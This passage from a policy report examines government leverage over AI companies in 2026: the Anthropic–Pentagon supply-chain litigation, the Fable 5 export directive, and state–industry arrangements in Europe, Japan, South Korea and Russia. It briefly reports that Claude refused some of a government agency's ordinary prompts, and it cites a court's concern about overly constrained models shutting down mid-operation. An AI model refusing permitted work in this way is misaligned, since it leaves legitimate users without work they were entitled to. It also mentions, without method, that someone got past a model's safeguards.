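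The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference with military technology during an active conflict. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reconsidered its designation in early June and upheld it.

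On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk under the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to a Reuters story in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

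In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, which gives this worry some basis. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The company trains separate models for national-security customers, and users of those models had reported only good performance, apart from the dispute over terms.

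The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. One refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company, and the other to a "person", which certainly includes one. The wording cannot explain why they disagreed about free speech, since both applied the same Constitution. Judge Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed the designation to contract terms and "Not Its Speech", according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

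If the appeals court is right, a company may criticise the Pentagon freely, but refusing the Pentagon's terms can be grounds for treating it as a security risk. Normally, a seller that cannot agree terms with a buyer just loses the sale. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, also notes that the department did not use the ordinary procurement channels for ending the relationship.

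### The position in November 2026

For now, each ruling applies only to the designation it reviewed. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. He could do so because Judge Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit cannot overturn a California court, so its ruling did not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

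Contractors may still avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. For a contractor that depends on the Pentagon, dropping one AI supplier is cheaper than working out exactly what the ban covers. Hegseth could therefore get some of the boycott that Judge Lin said he had no power to order.

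On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

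Legal commentators give reasons to think the full court might agree. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the petition was undecided and the September ruling was still in force.

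### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

While the Pentagon argued over how it could use Claude, other parts of the government wanted a say in when companies release their models. Trump signed an executive order on frontier models in June, after the White House withdrew an earlier version in late May. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects licences and compulsory approval. It lets labs voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a model before release so that officials can run classified tests, and it protects the companies' confidential information.

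Labs can legally decline, but The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation before major launches. Labs want federal contracts and need permits and chips, so they have reasons to meet this expectation and may find a formally voluntary arrangement difficult to leave.

On 12 June the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a lab's agreement by sending Anthropic an export-control directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud-computing division had alerted the government, which would mean that another private company's concerns prompted the intervention.

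The directive barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using the models, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic said this included its own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, but the company switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

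Export controls usually restrict what a company may send to particular countries or buyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this use of them an escalation with broad implications for AI developers. Companies also have weaker legal protection against export controls, because the main statute exempts most such decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a government agency in court. They can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic obtained a court order within a month in the supply-chain dispute. It would have been less likely to do so here, and the models were taken off the market immediately.

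In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on safety measures they had not made public. Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and large technology companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies accepted orders, made a bargain or wrote the measures themselves. It would also be hard for a company to challenge an unpublished understanding in court, or for Congress to amend one.

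### Who decided, and whether the company could appeal

| Case | Who decided, and on what authority | Could the company appeal? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google, by letting a contract lapse | It had nothing to appeal | Google left without a penalty |
| Pentagon AI memorandum, January 2026 | Hegseth, through his control of Pentagon purchasing | Not directly, but it could decline to sell | New AI contracts must allow any lawful use |
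| Defense Production Act threat, February | Hegseth, who never issued an order | Only if an order came | Pressure on Anthropic increased |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies, February | Trump, in a post that named no law | Yes, in federal court | Agencies dropped Claude; Judge Lin blocked the ban |
| Designation under section 3252, March | Hegseth | Yes, in federal court | Judge Lin struck it down |
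| Designation under the 2018 Act, March | Hegseth | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit | The court upheld it; a request for rehearing is pending |
| Early-access order, June | Trump, by executive order | It can decline to take part | Labs have a formal channel for showing models early |
| Fable 5 directive, June | Commerce Department, under export controls | Only on narrow grounds | Anthropic withdrew two models for about three weeks |
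| Unpublished safety measures, August | The White House and companies, on an unknown basis | Unknown | Unknown |

A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could also decline to bid for a military contract, but if officials insisted, a Chinese judge would be unlikely to rule that a minister had punished it for criticising the government. Most Chinese labs also release their models openly, which gives up the kind of control Anthropic was defending. A public quarrel like Anthropic's is therefore less likely in China, and its absence does not mean Chinese companies are content with what the state asks of them.

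### Growing command, or courts and contracts that still hold

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States, and that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership. Much of what happened in 2026 supports this view. The Pentagon adopted one set of terms for all its AI suppliers and used a measure designed for foreign threats against an American company that refused them. An appeals court approved the move. The Commerce Department made a lab withdraw its newest models, and companies came to expect that officials would see new models first. Trump has also shown interest in the government owning shares in the labs.

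Other evidence suggests that courts and contracts still matter. The government complied with Judge Lin's temporary order for more than five months. In the same spring, Anthropic sued the defence secretary, continued to criticise government policy and had what it called productive talks at the White House. Other companies and former officials took its side. Technology trade associations, former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government. This is close to what Friedberg's account of American distrust of the state would predict, except that the courts were divided and Congress, one of the institutions he relied on, played little part.

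The American government has gained more power to block AI companies than to direct them. The designation stopped Anthropic from selling to the Pentagon, and the Fable 5 directive stopped it from serving its customers. No official forced the company to build a weapon or change its research, and Hegseth did not carry out the one threat that would have compelled it to supply Claude on his terms. Trump and Hegseth did demand that Anthropic continue its services during a six-month handover, but Amodei had already offered to help with one.

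The power to block can still influence what companies agree to do. In the California case, Anthropic said that the penalties, if restored, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon, so the military had another source of advanced AI. Anthropic kept its limits, but it could not prevent AI from being used in ways it objected to if a competitor accepted the Pentagon's terms.

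Since 2018, the United States has moved towards state control in how it responds when AI companies refuse it. Google could leave the project with few consequences, whereas Anthropic could legally refuse but faced serious ones. The comparison is imperfect because Google ended its work, while Anthropic wanted to go on selling under its own conditions. A buyer has more reason to object to a seller setting conditions than to one leaving. But Anthropic had also offered to leave, and the government still punished it. How far the United States has moved depends partly on the full D.C. Circuit, which could still remove Anthropic's designation or make it a precedent for other companies.

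A few disputes cannot show how the government treats AI companies in general. Disputes become public when a company refuses and the government retaliates, so these cases omit companies that gave way quietly and officials who accepted a refusal. Most of the evidence also comes from one company under one administration, over less than a year. Trump's hostility to what he called a "woke" company may have mattered more than any lasting change in policy, and a later president could drop the "any lawful use" clause as easily as Hegseth introduced it.

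The disputes give even less support to Karelov's claim that China's success would cause the change. In their posts of 27 February, Trump and Hegseth wrote about who commands the American military, and neither mentioned China. They relied on American procurement law and threatened to use a Korean War-era American statute.

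## Country cases: Europe, Japan and South Korea

Of the countries Karelov called outsiders, America's allies are the best able to build the "combined national civil military complexes" he predicted. They have capital, engineers and established arms makers. They can also buy AI from the United States, although in 2025 several began to doubt that they could depend on it.

### Chatham House on defence technology and sovereign AI

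Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a boom in defence technology. By one estimate, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Europe gained at least five specialist defence funds in 2025, bringing its total to 13. Young companies such as Germany's Helsing, Finland's ICEYE and Portugal's Tekever now compete with established arms makers. Bego attributes the boom largely to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which pushed up military budgets and showed what armies could do with cheap commercial technology.

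The line between civilian and military companies has also blurred. Bego calls this "patriotic tech" and finds it most visible in the United States, but many European founders also say they want to strengthen the continent's defences. Governments have encouraged them by simplifying procurement and setting up agencies that help newcomers sell to the armed forces. The EU and Japan are making it easier for pension funds and other institutions to invest in dual-use technology. These measures make military work more attractive but do not make it harder for companies to refuse.

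Bego's third trend is the pursuit of sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power that a country controls and that foreigners cannot cut off. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened to end Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and briefly had an American company withhold satellite images. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his email after American sanctions. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology. The next month, the Dutch defence ministry announced that it would build its own cloud for classified data.

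Some of the paper supports Karelov. Bego presents China as an example of a government and its companies building an industry quickly by working closely together, though she also gives Israel and South Korea as smaller examples. She reports a bipartisan fear in Washington that China makes better military use of its commercial technology, which is the motive Karelov had in mind. In explaining the allies' motives, however, she emphasises Russian aggression and American unreliability. Bego calls her projections "inevitably speculative", and most of her evidence concerns investment, announcements and what founders say about themselves. It shows that companies and governments have grown closer, but gives little indication of which is in charge.

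### Britain: a leading lab with a foreign owner

DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI lab, has been American-owned since Google bought it in 2014, and no government took up Hogarth's suggestion of buying it out. Google has since decided how the lab's work may be used. DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on their technology staying out of military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Britain's defence ministry had no say in the sale condition or the policy change.

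British ministers could now probably stop the sale of an AI lab. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than a quarter of a British company that does certain kinds of AI work, and ministers can block the deal or attach conditions. This power does not give them a say in a lab's research.

Hogarth joined the government in 2023 as chair of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable models, most of them American, by agreement with their developers. This gives Britain some access to frontier models without owning a frontier lab, but the access is for safety testing. The state also pays for supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can apply to use, and in 2025 it set up a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies.

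Military support runs through separate channels. Bego describes UK Defence Innovation, which brings several defence innovation funds together. Ministers speak of a "defence dividend", the economic growth they expect from military spending. Companies can choose whether to seek this money, but those that do must offer something the armed forces can use.

### France: a military agency and its preferred lab

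France has gone further than Britain in tying a general-purpose AI lab to its armed forces. In May 2024 the armed forces ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD. The agency had just over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed for 300 in 2026, most of them at a technical centre in Bruz, Brittany (Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*). In March 2025, when the minister opened a second centre near Paris, AMIAD signed a cooperation protocol with Mistral, the Paris company that develops France's leading language models (Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025)).

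A broader three-year agreement followed in December 2025. It lets the armed forces and several public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The public bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. The software runs on France's own infrastructure, according to Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), so no foreign cloud company could switch it off.

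By October 2026 the uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling Pendragon, an experimental robotic unit (Thierry, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, 2026). The French Ministry of Defense and Mistral are also doing joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data (Mistral AI, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral*, 2026). Mistral is also helping to build Arcadia, a command system, with the arms makers Thales and Safran. Defence24 describes Arcadia as France's answer to the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO already uses.

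This channel is dependable, and it gives the French military closer access to a private lab than the public record shows the Chinese military has to DeepSeek. The French ministry has a contract with the developer and works with its researchers, whereas Chinese defence companies can download DeepSeek's models.

In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", putting it on a level with nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The phrase comes from EU law, which lets governments depart from the usual public purchasing rules to protect such interests. In the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), Vautrin says purchases that used to take months could now take weeks when necessary. The declaration covers AI built into systems that allow the use of force. It gives AMIAD more freedom as a buyer but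 places no new duty on sellers.

French officials are also using procurement to steer what established arms makers build. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to use open designs. Start-ups and AMIAD could then add AI to weapons made by other companies. This probably affects established arms makers more than it affects Mistral.

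Mistral remains a private company. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025 and, according to Bego, cited Europe's strategic autonomy as a reason. Mistral could decline to sign another military agreement, but a 2023 military planning law lets the French government require defence suppliers to fill its orders first. The law also widened the government's power to requisition goods and services when the country faces a serious threat. These powers resemble those in the American Defense Production Act. Mistral has cooperated willingly so far, so the government has not had to test how they would apply to a language model.

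### Germany: owning the software and leaving the company alone

Helsing, the Munich company at the centre of German military AI, is a weaker test of Karelov's claim than Mistral because it aimed to sell to armed forces from the start. Its success is therefore not evidence that Berlin drew a civilian lab into defence work. The case does illustrate how much control an elected parliament can keep over such a company's largest customer.

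On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €540 million for attack drones. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* says that roughly half was for 4,300 HX-2 drones from Helsing and half for 2,200 drones from its Berlin rival Stark Defence. The defence ministry had planned to spend up to €4.4 billion over several years. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per company and required the ministry to seek approval before spending more.

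The HX-2 drone has approved funding and passed trials with live warheads in mid-November, but Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the firm orders so far cover only the work of qualifying it for service.

German politicians also worried about who owned the suppliers. The American investor Peter Thiel holds a stake in Stark, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, asked the company how much influence the stake gave Thiel. According to Space War, Stark put the stake below 10 per cent and Pistorius said he was satisfied. The politicians objected to American influence over a German weapon, which is a concern about dependence.

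In November Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, mission software for a planned uncrewed combat aircraft. The state owns the software (Großwald, *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code*, 2026), so the German government can, at least in principle, have another company maintain it if Helsing fails or withdraws. The government obtained this strong form of assured access through a contract, without buying a stake in Helsing.

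The German government does buy stakes in arms companies when it sees a reason to. In June the same committee cleared the purchase of 40 per cent of the tank maker KNDS for up to €7.2 billion, with board seats and a "golden share", a special share that carries extra rights, over its German subsidiary (Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Germany's €7.2 Billion Purchase* (2026)). The German family owners were selling, and France would keep 40 per cent. For reasons unrelated to AI, Berlin wanted to match France's influence over a company that both armies need.

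Germany's strongest restriction on refusing military work applies to universities. In 2024 Bavaria, where Helsing has its headquarters, banned "civil clauses", which are university pledges not to do military research. The same law requires universities to work with the armed forces when this is needed for national security. A duty to cooperate is one of the clearest distinguishing features of China's system, so Bavaria moved slightly in China's direction. But the law covers only public institutions in one German state, and a private AI lab in Munich can still refuse to work with the army.

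### The European Union: money and computers, but no army

The EU influences AI companies mainly by regulating them and by offering money and computing time. It has no army and leaves most defence decisions to its members, so it cannot give a military assured access to AI the way a national government can.

For most of the time since 2018, the EU kept civilian and military research apart. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, was set up for civilian applications, while a separate European Defence Fund paid for military projects. That separation is weakening. Bego notes that in March 2025 the European Commission said the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, would invest in dual-use companies. A start-up with a military customer can now apply for money once meant for civilian work.

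*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) puts the EU's AI funding at €1 billion a year until 2027 and describes EuroHPC, a programme through which European countries share supercomputers. Both support research and industry. A company that trains a model on one of these machines does not have to give the model to an army, and a French ministry that wants to use it must make its own agreement with the developer.

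European funding can work against the kind of national complex that Karelov predicted. France's bid for EU money for Arcadia included around ten manufacturers from several countries. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (October 2026) reported that the bid failed because the project seemed, for the time being, "too typically French". France can still build the system with its own money, but the more closely a government ties a project to its national champions, the harder it may be to persuade other EU members to help pay for it.

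### Japan: the military competes for researchers

Japan's defence ministry had little leverage in attracting civilian researchers, because many Japanese scientists have refused military work since the Second World War. In 2015 the ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency began offering grants for basic research to universities, public institutes and companies. It promised not to classify the results and to let researchers publish them. Even so, in 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, warned that the programme involved too much government intervention in research. Some universities barred their staff from applying.

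A programme that has to offer such promises falls far short of giving the state a standing right to the technology. The grants began three years before Karelov's article, so they cannot be a response to the Chinese success he described.

Since then the ministry has become more ambitious. In October 2024 the agency opened a defence innovation institute modelled on DARPA and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which China's military had also studied. Any resemblance between the Japanese and Chinese offices therefore comes partly from a shared American model. According to Bego, the government made it a priority in 2026 to move public research money towards dual-use technology.

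Most of Japan's support for AI is civilian. Bego describes subsidies for domestic cloud computing, help for Japanese AI companies and an effort to use the country's strength in making semiconductors. The government links these policies to economic security, meaning protection against being cut off from essential goods and services. The subsidies give cloud companies that accept them a reason to keep their data centres in Japan, but do not make them military suppliers.

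A 2023 Japanese law allows state ownership in limited cases. If a maker of essential military equipment is about to leave the business and no other remedy works, the defence ministry can acquire the production facilities and hire a company to run them. Parliament was worried about old suppliers abandoning unprofitable work. The law would be poorly suited to taking over an AI lab, whose most valuable asset is its staff.

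### South Korea: a state contest for model developers

Officials make more direct choices in South Korea's civilian programme than in any other in this group. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT began a contest to develop national AI models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models. It initially chose five teams (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three were left, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

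The August round shows how much depends on the ministry's criteria. The ministry gave the start-up Motif Technologies the lowest overall mark and eliminated it, even though Motif had the best score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, while the ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

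In this respect Seoul intervenes more than Beijing, which has largely left China's frontier labs to compete for customers and investors. But a Korean company that is eliminated loses its state support and can still stay in business, and Motif felt free to dispute the result in public.

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast AI was advancing, the South Korean government announced a programme for frontier models, separate from its sovereign model project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob asks why anyone would use the sovereign project's models if the new programme produces better ones. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the sovereign project was also meant to reach the frontier, which has since moved. The ministry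 says it has not decided whether to create a special company for frontier AI. If it did, and the state held the shares, South Korea's position on state ownership of AI could change substantially.

None of this gives the army a right to the winning models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, describes the contest as a way to spread AI through industry and public services. The best-documented military work involves companies that left the contest. Naver Cloud set up a defence team in June 2026 and proposed systems that would combine battlefield data for commanders and keep working on ships and at frontline bases when the network failed. NC AI and the arms maker Hyundai Rotem won a place in a project for the state-run Agency for Defense Development. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reports that NC AI will build a "world model", which lets machines simulate physical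 surroundings, to help train and coordinate military robots.

*독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) reports that former contestants are using the skills they gained in the contest for defence, shipbuilding and robotics. Public support for civilian AI has therefore indirectly given the military more capable suppliers. Beijing wants a similar result from military-civil fusion, but the Korean companies chose defence as a market after losing state backing elsewhere, and Naver's plan to place engineers with military users follows Palantir's example.

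South Korea also wants AI to protect its power grids and other essential systems from cyberattack. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported in July that fear of losing access to foreign models had accelerated this effort. A month earlier, the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. In September, the South Korean government chose a group led by Naver Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model (*Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, The Korea Herald, 2026).

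### China's example, American pressure or older habits

Real changes support the case for convergence with China. Since 2018 France has built a military AI agency around a close relationship with one private lab. South Korea's government has begun choosing which developers to support, Germany has acquired military software that it can control, and Japan and the EU have moved civilian research money towards dual-use work. Officials in most of these places now have more influence over AI companies' goals, and their armed forces have better access to the companies' products.

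Bavaria restricted its universities and France strengthened its emergency powers, but none of these governments has created a general duty, like the one in China's intelligence law, for AI companies to assist the security services. China also tightened its rules after 2018, so the gap in how freely companies can refuse to help the state may well have stayed the same or grown.

Allies trying to reduce their dependence on America would favour domestic suppliers, prevent foreigners from being able to shut off their systems, and act soon after an American threat. Much of what the allies did fits this pattern. France runs Mistral's models on its own machines and is building an alternative to Palantir's system. German politicians raised questions about an American shareholder, and South Korea sped up work on its cybersecurity model when access to foreign ones looked uncertain. The French declaration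 of June 2026 does not mention China, but it does include the aims of controlling the dependencies that the ministry accepts and being ready for a major war by 2030.

Dependence on American technology explains the timing better than it explains the differences between countries. Britain relies on that technology at least as much as France does, but has not built a comparable partnership between its armed forces and one domestic lab. Older habits of industrial policy help explain the differences. France launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer industry, after Washington held back a supercomputer that the French nuclear weapons programme wanted and an American company took control of the computer maker Bull. Japan's industry ministry brought rival companies together in 1982 to build computers for AI. South Korea founded its Agency for Defense Development in 1970 and spent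 that decade steering credit to conglomerates that built heavy industry and weapons. Britain, by contrast, has for decades been unusually open to foreign takeovers.

These two explanations are complementary: American pressure gave governments a reason to act, and each used the methods it already knew. Neither explanation requires China's success to be the cause, as Karelov's claim does. Officials may have studied China privately, and fear of Chinese competition surely helped them win support for spending, but the institutions they built have clear French, Korean or American precedents.

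A policy of independence from America could later make these countries more like China. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. A French government that had ruled out American and Chinese suppliers would have far fewer substitutes for Mistral, and so a stronger reason to use its emergency powers if Mistral refused its terms. Freely downloadable models would reduce this problem, as they do for the Chinese military.

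| Case | Who owns the companies? | Who sets their goals? | Does the military have assured access? | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google owns DeepMind; ministers can block some sales | Owners; the state offers funds and computing | No general right; contracts | Yes |
| France | Private investors own Mistral | Mistral, with growing military demand | Yes, to Mistral's models under a three-year agreement | Yes, outside emergency and priority-order powers |
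| Germany | Private investors own Helsing | Helsing, within limits set by its military customer | To state-owned mission software; otherwise by contract | Yes; Bavaria restricts its universities |
| European Union | It owns no leading lab | Companies, influenced by grants and rules | No; members make their own arrangements | Yes |
| Japan | Private owners; the state can acquire some arms production facilities | Companies and researchers, influenced by subsidies | No general right; grants and contracts | Yes |
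| South Korea | Conglomerates and start-ups; a special company is undecided | The ministry, for teams that want its support | No right to the contest's models; contracts with other developers | Yes |

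## Country cases: Russia, India and the Gulf states

Karelov's prediction should be more likely to hold in Russia, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia than among America's allies, which began with private AI companies and had to win them over. The state already dominated much of the economy in Russia and the two Gulf monarchies, and Indian ministers and generals explicitly call for "civil-military fusion".

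### Russia's chain of command for AI

In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference that language models can influence the views of entire nations, and he called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russia's own models (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025). Putin thought existing working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to spread AI across the country, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS.

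Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and German Gref, who runs Sberbank, the country's largest bank, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). Another member, Tigran Khudaverdyan, is a former executive of the search company Yandex. A caption in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) calls him an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, so the company still has someone on the commission.

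Regional governors had to set up their own commissions, and Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России* reports that 89 regions have done so. That is every region Russia claims, including occupied parts of Ukraine. Putin also ordered the government to collect scientific and technical information centrally for training large Russian models, according to Profile's *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей*.

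Russia's arrangement looks more like the pooling Karelov described than any other outside China. The heads of the army, the security service and the main AI developer belong to one commission, and the state is to supply data for the models. It is less clear what the commission has achieved. At its first meeting, in May, members discussed selling Russian AI abroad and a plan for using AI in the economy and public services from 2027 to 2030, according to the Kremlin's Russian-language account. The account mentions no military matters, but any such discussions would probably be secret. In November Putin replaced one of the two co-chairs, who had left the government (Vesti's *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ*, 2026).

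### Sberbank, Yandex and the shortage of chips

In Russia, the state and AI companies influence each other. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat language models, and Sberbank helped draft the national AI strategy that Putin signed in 2019. That year Sberbank also joined Yandex and other companies in an industry association, the AI Alliance. Bondar reports that the alliance co-wrote a 2025 government paper on regulating AI, which critics thought favoured companies by easing their access to data and reducing their liability.

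Yandex is privately owned, but the state has long had influence over it. In 2009 the company sold Sberbank a "golden share" for one euro that let it veto the sale of large stakes, and in 2019 a public-interest foundation took over the share and gained wider powers. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, kept some of the foreign assets and built Nebius, a computing company based in the Netherlands that later signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft.

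*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) cites Nebius as an example of what Russia has lost. War, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened the gap with other countries, and GigaChat is a niche product that sells mainly at home, particularly to the state. The social media company VK has state support and little competition, yet its shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value in five years. Kiselev blames weak property rights and dependent courts, and argues that regimes run by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation. China does not fit this argument well, because its courts are no more independent than Russia's and Kiselev himself names DeepSeek as a company that is changing the world economy. Sanctions and the loss of engineers explain more of the difference between the two countries.

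Russia's official target for computing power is modest. According to Bondar, the strategy aims to raise national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. That takes about 1,000 to 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, depending on the precision of the calculations. Funding has also been short. In 2020 Russian media reported that the government had cut the budget of a four-year federal AI project from 124.8 billion roubles to 27.7 billion.

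Russian developers therefore adapt foreign models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. This conflicts with Putin's demand, quoted in NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, that national models be "trained and fully controlled by Russian specialists at all stages". Russia has built the most complete system for directing AI of any outsider, but it has little frontier AI.

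### Where pooling has helped Russia

Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* argues that computing power matters less for military uses of AI, and that Russia has become "quite competitive" in them. In December 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that deliveries of unmanned systems with automatic target acquisition had begun that year (TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*).

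Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who took captured V2Us apart found no equipment that would let an operator control them, but found computers powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones also seemed to use painted markings to recognise one another and fly as a group. The conclusion remains only probable, because Bondar relies on Ukrainian analysis and open sources, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising such weapons.

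How Russia got this far is more useful for judging Karelov. Bondar compares several development projects:

- Kronshtadt, a developer close to the state, worked on ambitious ideas for swarms and struggled to field them in useful numbers.
- ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, sells to both civilian and military customers and could improve its software with data from both.
- Civilian engineers and volunteers built the cheap Molniya drone in what Bondar calls the "garage". The state paid for mass production after the drone had proved itself at the front.

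In drone training, too, a private project came before the state one. Mikhail Filippov, an entrepreneur, founded Project Archangel in 2022 to teach drone operators, and it spread to about 20 Russian cities. In 2024 the defence ministry set up its own centre, Rubicon, modelled it partly on Archangel and absorbed some of the best volunteer units.

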